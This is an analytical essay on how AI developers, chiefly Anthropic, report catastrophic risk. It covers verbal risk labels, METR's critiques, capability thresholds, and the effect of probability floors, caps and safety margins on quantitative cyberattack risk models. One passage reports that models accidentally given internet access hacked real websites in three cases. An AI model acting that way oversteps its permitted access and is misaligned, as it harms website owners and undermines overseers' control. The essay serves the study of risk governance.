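METR was much more critical of the "very low" label for automated research. The danger is that models take over researchers' work and speed up progress faster than society can handle. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and had all said that the model could not replace a researcher, up to 17% of all staff could have disagreed, by the same 95% bound that applies to clean tests. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a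 missing answer as a "no", and that its argument did not account for the danger of research speeding up substantially before machines could do all of it. METR recommended giving employees finer response options, so the survey's answer scale may also have been too coarse.

METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" label if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the label because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research in any important field.

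These reviews are valuable mainly for what METR found out about the arguments. METR's agreement with the labels shows less, because nobody has defined the labels. If Anthropic believed the risk was one in 100,000 and METR believed it was 0.5%, both could agree that it was "very low", although METR's figure would be 500 times as high. METR found a related problem in the sabotage report, where Anthropic had not said, even roughly, how much or what kind of misaligned behaviour would count as evidence that a model had dangerous goals.

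### A label for the present and beliefs about the future

A developer can sincerely label the risk from its current models as low and still be much more worried about future ones. Anthropic's April update on Mythos Preview said the company would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and readers took the first version to mean that it had an achievable path to doing so. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that this was incorrect or misleading. In his view, Anthropic had no plan with more than a 10% chance of keeping the existential risk it imposes below 2%, as a reasonable assessor would judge that risk in advance. He also understood that many of the company's employees, including people who worked on the report, did not believe in such a path either. He still thought Anthropic would probably avoid causing a catastrophe.

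Anthropic replied that it had meant only the specific faults it had found in Mythos Preview, and changed the text to say so. The correction removed the overstatement, but the label still differs from what some staff expect. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, has written that he does not believe voluntary policies can keep AI risk low on their own. Greenblatt's account of what other employees think is second-hand, so it can't show how widely they share this view.

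"Very low" can still be true of one model in one month, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the company's overall course is safe. A forecast for a stated period, such as the next five years, would be harder to misread.

### Why "very low" became "low"

According to Axios, Anthropic raised its label for misalignment in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a test in which the company accidentally gave its models internet access 141,006 times. The models hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic noticed only when it searched its old records after similar events at OpenAI.

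According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concluded that its claims supported a risk label of "very low" for the pathways it had listed, but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Moving up one label is a crude way to correct for the chance that an argument is mistaken. Still, readers who know both labels can see that the increase came from doubt rather than from the analysis.

Mowshowitz agreed with the higher label but pointed out that Anthropic had little choice, because it had rated the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its sources.

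An assessment can also rest on a fact that later turns out to be wrong. In February, Anthropic supported its "very low but not negligible" rating for known types of weapon partly by describing filters that block dangerous answers in real time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters were off for some chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in August and, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, revised its earlier assessment. Stating the risk to three decimal places in February would not have revealed the gap, but an explanation of how the estimate would change if the filters failed might have shown readers how much it depended on them.

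The Next Web considers the missing filters the most serious problem in the August report, but most news coverage led with the change from "very low" to "low". A short label is easy to put in a headline, so it can draw attention away from facts that matter more.

### When a company cannot rule a danger out

Developers also have to answer yes-or-no questions about their models. A capability threshold is a described ability, such as substantially helping an amateur make a biological weapon, that triggers safeguards when a company judges that a model has it. The evidence often supports neither a clear yes nor a clear no, but the company still has to round to one.

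An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to round up, since it could keep its lighter safeguards only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from weapons was low, so it introduced its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards, which include the filters. Nine months later, by Karnofsky's account, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a well-funded randomised trial.

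Rounding up is sensible when safeguards cost little compared with the harm they would prevent. Suppose they cost $10 million and would prevent $200 million of expected harm if the model has a dangerous ability. They are worth buying if the chance that it has the ability is above 5%, but a company that rounded to the more likely answer would wait until the chance was above 50%.

A company can round up a risk without reporting it dishonestly. If it believes there is a 10% chance that its model has crossed a threshold, it can truthfully say "we cannot rule it out", but not "the model has crossed the threshold". It then acts as if the model had crossed, which is the purpose of a safety margin. But the company could also say "we cannot rule it out" if it believed the chance was 90%, so readers learn little about how close the model is to the threshold.

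OpenAI used the same reasoning in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out "critical" abilities in cyberattacks. Rounding up meant later sales for OpenAI, a bigger sacrifice than Anthropic made in May 2025. Anthropic could still release its models with extra protection, which took effort and caused customers some inconvenience. A company that accepts a delay gives stronger evidence that it takes its own doubt seriously.

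For automated research, Anthropic now seems to round in the other direction. Under version 3.0 of its policy, a model reaches the threshold when the company determines that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one, so doubt alone does not trigger anything. In August, according to Webull, Anthropic said that AI had made its own research significantly faster, though probably not twice as fast, and that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. It was less confident than before that the models were below the threshold, but still treated them as below it. Under the older rule, this loss of confidence would have been an argument for treating them as above it.

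A company can also change the threshold instead of the estimate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Mowshowitz notes that the August report defines its thresholds in more detail than before, and that the threshold for novel weapons now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He expects developers to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous without crossing it. That may lead to reasonable decisions, but it means readers can't rely on the phrase "below the threshold" to tell how risk has changed from one report to the next.

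### Do costly commitments distort the assessment?

The consequences of crossing a threshold may influence whether a company admits to having crossed it. Under Anthropic's old policy, the next thresholds would have required safeguards strong enough to stop state-backed attackers from stealing a model. Karnofsky argued in February 2026 that the company could not achieve this in time without pausing development, possibly for years. He thought declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, with little benefit to the public. He described enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track.

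This is the incentive to understate that theory predicts near a threshold, and people inside companies rarely describe it openly. However, Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had actually made unreasonable judgements, so his account is evidence of pressure, not of false reports. His admission is more believable because it is unflattering to his employer, but he also had a motive for making it, since he was defending Anthropic's decision to give up a commitment that might have cost the company a great deal.

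Anthropic's remedy was to separate the assessment of risk from its consequences. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy drops the commitment to pause if the company can't keep risks acceptable. It also turns the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. A Risk Report therefore only has to describe the risk, however high it is. Bowman and colleagues had already called their pilot a "risk report" because they were not arguing that the company had met a level set in advance.

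The new policy has some protections against convenient wording. Anthropic shares the unredacted reports with its regular staff, who can compare the labels with their own beliefs, and employees can report violations anonymously. But the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each report, and both have an interest in its conclusion. A "high" rating can also still bring extra duties. If Anthropic judges the risk from systems like its own to be high across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to its competitors, it must publish a further analysis of those competitors and of its efforts to promote regulation. If that justification plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the report. These duties are much less burdensome than a pause, so the temptation to stop at "low" should be weaker than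 it was at the old thresholds, though it remains.

Events since February are consistent with Karnofsky's argument but do not prove it. Within six months of dropping the commitment, Anthropic had raised its label for misalignment to "low" and disclosed the missing filters. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, found that they contained alarming information the company did not have to reveal. But the cybersecurity incidents gave Anthropic a strong reason to raise the label whatever its incentives were. A "low" label would probably not have triggered a pause under the old policy either, so a case where the honest label is "high" would be a better test.

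Williams and Freund accept that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare thresholds crossed. They add that its escape clause, which let the company relax its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones, would also have given it a reason to argue that its models added little to the existing risk, even if that was untrue, so that it could go ahead. They conclude that admitting the constraint is better than retaining a promise the company would not honour.

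They worry most about how people would react if a company published a report calling the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway. They expect a much weaker reaction than to a pause, which everyone would notice. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and so is "grading its own homework". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a two-part critique, focuses on trust. It lists commitments that Anthropic abandoned, including the one not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and raises the question of whether the company had benefited from people who relied on its promises.

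Another remedy would keep the consequences but have someone other than the developer make the judgement. Anthropic's policy says that outside bodies should ideally decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate. For now, it requires outside review only if a report both covers a model that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams and leaves out important information. According to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could at least commit to working with independent reviewers, which would encourage more such organisations to form.

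### Words when a number would be a guess

The best argument for labels is that nobody knows the probabilities. In February, Anthropic called novel biological and chemical weapons an "inherently uncertain threat model", and a randomised trial had not settled whether the risk from known weapons was high or low. A team that wrote "0.3%" might be unable to explain why it had not written "0.03%" or "3%". Journalists would quote the figure without its caveats, and competitors might treat it as a target. Security officials became more extreme and less accurate in the experiment when they answered in percentages, which is another reason for caution because nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes.

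A phrase such as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" conveys both an estimate and how far to trust it, which a single percentage does not. METR could also find the faults in Anthropic's survey without knowing what number the company had in mind.

Anthropic also uses its risk labels to justify decisions. It concluded in February that, with risks this low, continuing to develop and release models passed a cost-benefit test for society. Suppose the benefits are worth 10,000 lives and a catastrophe would kill ten million people. If "low" means a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, the expected loss is 1,000 lives and the company should continue, but if it means 1%, the expected loss is 100,000 lives and the company should stop. Anyone who draws the conclusion has therefore already guessed the size of the risk, and others can't examine that guess when it is reported only as "low".

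The company could be more open about its ignorance by replacing "low" with a wide range, such as "between one in 10,000 and 1%". Giving the range requires no more knowledge than saying "low", and the experiments on public trust suggest that readers would not hold it against the company. The range would also show that the cost-benefit conclusion holds at one end and fails at the other. Greenblatt gave figures for his own objection, 10% and 2%, although he was guessing too. Anthropic's staff could have answered that the right figures were 60% and 1%, and outsiders could then have asked both sides for their reasons.

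## What a floor or cap would do to numerical AI risk estimates

Some researchers put numbers on AI risk, so we can calculate what a floor or cap would change. Their most developed models cover cyberattacks, which happen often enough to provide data.

### How experts build up an estimate

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) treats risk as the product of the frequency of attempted attacks, their probability of success, and the harm a successful attack does. The method starts with a scenario, such as a criminal gang holding a small company's data to ransom, and splits the attack into steps that must all succeed. It then uses past incidents to estimate the probability that each step would succeed without AI.

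There are no records of how much a new model would help the gang, so experts answer hypothetical questions tied to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. For example, if a certain task is the hardest that a model can reliably solve, how likely is a gang with full access to that model to develop working malware? Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts discuss their answers and may revise them. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value for every step from the experts' ranges, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. The result is an estimate such as "a 10% chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, and nine cybersecurity experts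 took part in the estimates of AI's effect.

A floor distorts a range less than a single figure. If an expert's lowest, best and highest values for a step are 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%, a 1% floor turns them into 1%, 1% and 5%. The best guess doubles, but the average of the three values rises by only a quarter, from 1.9% to 2.3%, because the high value makes up most of the total and the floor doesn't change it.

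Experts may also reject floored figures. Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was reviewing, and the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. He was only one reviewer, but a specialist who saw "1%" for a step that almost never succeeds would probably object too.

### How a floor can hide a danger

A floor can hide the risk an AI model adds to an existing danger, even though people usually think of floors as cautious because they can only raise a stated risk. The figure that matters in such cases is the increase in risk due to the model, and a floor can reduce the stated increase to zero.

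*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sketches a common threshold for biological weapons. It would apply when experts' estimates imply that AI has multiplied an attacker's chance of success by a fixed factor, such as two. Suppose AI raises that chance from 0.1% to 0.4%, a fourfold increase that is well past the threshold. Under a 1% floor, both figures become "1%", so the model appears to make no difference and nobody adds safeguards. Subtracting the figures instead of dividing them doesn't help, because the difference is zero. The threshold remains a sketch because nobody has collected the estimates it needs.

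Floors can also make a Bayesian network understate risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on other variables. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends these networks because they combine different kinds of evidence and update the result when new evidence arrives. In these updates, a small probability often makes a piece of evidence strong.

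Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to an attacker, and an alarm goes off for 90% of attackers but only 0.1% of harmless users. An account that sets off the alarm then has a 47% chance of belonging to an attacker. If a floor meant to prevent complacency raises the false alarm rate in the network's table to 1%, that chance falls to 8%, and the alarm looks much less reliable than it is. Applying the floor only to the network's final output would avoid this.

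Jackson and colleagues also want thresholds to be quantitative "so that we know when we are approaching them". A floor at the threshold would remove that warning, because every model with an estimated risk below it would get the same reported figure.

### Recomputing a published estimate

Anterola and colleagues published enough figures on cyberattacks for readers to recompute their result under different limits. Their model estimates how much extra harm criminals and states would do in a year with an AI system as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It covers ten kinds of attack, from simple phishing to strategic attacks on countries. For each kind, the model multiplies the number of additional attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success.

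If anyone could use the system over the internet, the total harm would be $67.9 billion a year. If only customers the developer had vetted could use it, the total would be $0.32 billion. The estimated share of harm that would remain under vetting is 0.1% for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass the checks, and 9% for the most capable states, which could pose as ordinary customers.

They compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure they borrow from a California law on catastrophic AI risk, and also consider a stricter benchmark of $500 million. (The law refers to the damage from a single incident, so they use it only as a rough guide to yearly harm.)

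The recomputation below is an illustration, since Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and warn against basing release decisions on them. The recomputation applies each step-by-step limit to the chance of success and to the fraction of harm that remains under vetted access. It leaves the number of attempts and the harm per success unchanged. The final result is a sum of money, which a floor on probabilities cannot limit directly, so the "final figure" here is the overall fraction of harm that remains, which is 0.47% without a limit.

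| Rule | Yearly harm with vetted access | Below $1 billion? | Below $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $0.32 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 1% floor on every step | $0.69 billion | Yes | No |
| 1% floor on the final figure only | $0.68 billion | Yes | No |
| Grid of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% on every step | $5.6 to 7.7 billion | No | No |
| Grid of 0.1, 1, 10, 50 and 90% on every step | $0.41 billion | Yes | Yes |

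At the main benchmark of $1 billion, only the evenly spaced grid changes the decision. Its lowest value is 10%, so rounding to it implies that a tenth of the harm always gets through the vetting. (The range of results depends on whether values halfway between two steps are rounded up or down.) The other grid also has five values, but the low ones are spaced by factors of ten. If each figure is rounded to the proportionally nearest value, the result stays close to the original and both decisions stay the same. Murray and colleagues' survey of other methods describes a similar proposal by Wisakanto and others, which uses bands that span orders of magnitude.

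Both floors change the decision at the $500 million benchmark. A 1% floor would do so however good the vetting was, because a developer must show that less than 0.74% of the harm remains, and the floor forbids it to report a figure that low. At the $1 billion benchmark, the threshold is 1.5%, so a developer can still pass. But the whole calculation scales with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. If the true cost is $1 trillion, the top of the range that Anterola and colleagues use, vetted access comes to $0.63 billion without a floor and about $1.4 billion with either floor, so both floors would change the decision at this benchmark too.

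A floor on every step does hardly more harm here than a floor on the final figure. Floors on many small probabilities can compound, but most of the ten calculations have only one factor below 1%, so the floor raises the product only once. Anterola and colleagues also split some attacks into finer steps, none of which has a probability below 10%. For a strategic attack by a state, the steps multiply to a 0.4% chance of success. A floor on every step doesn't change that figure, while a floor on the result raises it to 1%. Floors on steps would distort the figures much more in a model of biological weapons, where several stages may each be very unlikely to succeed.

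The floor on every step also distorts each group's share of the remaining harm, which the totals don't show. Without a limit, skilled criminal groups account for about half of that harm and unskilled ones for 8%. Under the floor, the unskilled groups account for 38% and become the largest category. A developer that relied on these figures would focus on keeping out amateurs when most of the danger came from professionals.

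A cap would err in the more dangerous direction. If nobody could state a chance of success above 5%, the estimate for unrestricted access would fall from $67.9 billion to $17.9 billion, which is still far above both benchmarks. But for a developer whose safeguards let 2% of the harm through in every category, the estimate would fall from $1.36 billion to $0.36 billion, and the developer would pass two tests it should fail.

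### Thresholds for AI risk

A cap or floor can change a decision only if the estimate is compared with a threshold. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argued that companies should define how much risk they will accept, but should not yet let that figure alone decide releases, because risk estimates are too unreliable. They recommended using the risk threshold to work out which abilities would be too dangerous without further safeguards, and then relying mainly on tests for those abilities.

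This advice makes small errors in a stated probability matter less, because the probability affects a release only through the choice of capability threshold. But it can also make errors persist. If a floor makes an acceptable level of capability look too dangerous, the resulting threshold will hold back every later model that reaches that level until someone revises the threshold.

Koessler and colleagues also collected thresholds from other industries, and a 1% floor would be incompatible with many of them. In Britain, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if a member of the public has more than a one-in-10,000 chance of being killed by it in a year. With a 1% floor, operators would have to report every plant's risk as at least 100 times that limit. Industries also adjust their thresholds to the breadth of the risk. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three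 hazards of a rocket launch, but later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A fixed floor doesn't adjust in this way, so it interferes more when an institution divides the risk more finely.

Since 2024, legislators have focused more on the size of the possible harm than on its probability. California's SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Anterola and colleagues point out that it penalises a company for breaking its own framework rather than a shared standard.

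The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, asks them to model and estimate large-scale risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. A company and a regulator could therefore disagree about whether a coarse scale was good enough.

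Anterola and colleagues largely follow the 2024 advice. Their proposed common minimum for cyberattacks is a test of a model's ability to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once the model's success rate was distinguishable from zero. Two models released in April 2026 were the first to complete the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in three of ten at first and six of ten in a later evaluation.

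A floor on the reported success rate would make this test useless. If testers had to report at least 1%, every model would appear to have crossed the line, including those that had never succeeded. The test is already very sensitive, since one success in ten attempts is enough to cross the line. Anterola and colleagues try to keep a single lucky run from deciding the result by requiring the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, but one success in ten attempts puts the lower end at about 0.25%.

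The threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research is a rate of progress, not a probability. It is set at five times the usual rate for at least three months, measured with an index of benchmark scores. Progress up to Mythos Preview was calculated to be 2.7 times the usual rate. A floor or cap on probabilities would not affect this threshold, but the threshold also does not measure how likely a catastrophe is.

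### What companies say they will accept

Companies rarely give half of the information that a risk threshold needs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, scoring each framework on 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%.

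None of the twelve stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Some gave a figure for severity. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's refers to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company says what probability of such an event it would tolerate.

The companies were just as reluctant to put numbers on their safeguards. No framework set a measurable target, such as that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around a model's restrictions succeed. Cohere rated the likelihood of various harms in words, from "low" to "very high".

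SaferAI has an interest in this standard because it develops numerical risk models, and it helped write the framework of one of the companies, G42. Still, anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability. The assessment covers the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded the February 2026 one, but the newer version does not require probabilities either.

These companies don't yet state probabilities, so a cap or floor would have nothing to apply to. Requiring them to state a probability would inform the public much more than limiting how small it could be.

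### A safety margin instead of a floor

An institution that distrusts low estimates can leave them as stated and apply a safety margin, multiplying each estimate by a fixed factor before comparing it with the risk threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the factor is five. If a team believes the risk is 0.1%, it reports 0.1%, and the institution treats it as 0.5% and allows the release. If a team believes the risk is 0.8%, it reports 0.8%, and the institution treats it as 4% and holds the model back.

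A 1% floor gives less protection in the same situation. Both teams write "1%", and if the rule allows releases at or below 1%, both models go ahead. Raising the floor above the threshold would protect the public from underestimates, but only by blocking every model regardless of its estimate. A margin would still allow the release of a model with a low enough estimate.

Stelling and colleagues say that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. The size of the margin can also reflect a known uncertainty. The top of the range for the world's cybercrime losses is twice the central estimate, so a twofold margin would cover that source of error. With a threshold of $1 billion, the central estimate would then have to be below $500 million, which is the stricter benchmark that Anterola and colleagues consider. Vetted access passes at $320 million.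 It would fail with a fourfold margin, which lowers the limit to $250 million and which someone might want because nobody has measured how well the vetting works.

A margin can also reward a developer for finding out more. Suppose the institution multiplies a risk estimate by five if nobody has checked it and by two after an independent audit. A developer that believes the risk is 0.3% would fail without the audit, because the institution would treat the estimate as 1.5%. With the audit it would pass at 0.6%, provided the auditors agreed with the estimate.

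Safety margins have some of the same weaknesses as floors. If an attack has five steps and experts double the probability of each one to be safe, the overall estimate rises 32-fold and nobody can tell how much caution has been added. The institution should apply the margin once, to the final figure, and publish its size in advance so that the institution can't reduce it before an important launch.

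A margin also doesn't reduce a team's incentive to understate its figure. With a threshold of 1%, a fivefold margin moves the tempting figure from 1% to 0.2%. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors, or asking different people about each stage of an attack. Somebody who estimates only one stage can't easily keep the total just below the limit. A regulator could also look for a cluster of estimates at 0.2%, which a 1% floor would hide.

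### Are the estimates good enough for any of this to matter?

Many experts doubt that AI risk estimates mean much yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most advanced systems. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper on open problems draws on a workshop with 22 experts, note that nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes against catastrophes that have not happened. Small changes in a model's assumptions can greatly change its result. Most models also treat their inputs as independent, although a system good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too.

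A floor that roughly doubles the cyberattack model's result looks unimportant next to the uncertainties in the model's inputs. Anterola and colleagues estimate a skilled gang's chance of success at 60% from Mythos Preview's test results, but at only 8.4% when they multiply the probabilities of the separate steps. They don't resolve the disagreement. Using the lower figure would cut the estimate for vetted access from $0.32 billion to $0.18 billion. The range for the world's cybercrime losses is even wider, with its top ten times its bottom.

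That is a fair objection to arguing about the second digit of an estimate, and to treating the 1% floor as a serious error at the $1 billion benchmark. But it doesn't justify the evenly spaced grid, which multiplies the result by about 18 to 24, adding more error than the whole range of cybercrime losses. It doesn't justify a cap either, because a cap could further lower an estimate that may already be too low. Workshop participants suggested combining several weak sources of evidence to get at least the order of magnitude right. A grid with steps of a factor of ten would suit that aim without implying more precision.

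Unreliable models can still be useful for comparisons. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard first. A developer might not believe that vetted access would cause exactly $0.32 billion of harm a year, yet be fairly confident that it is much riskier than letting only its own staff use the system. Anterola and colleagues put the harm from staff-only use at less than $0.01 billion a year. A 1% floor on every step would raise the two estimates to $0.69 billion and $0.68 billion, and the developer would see almost no reason to keep the system in-house.
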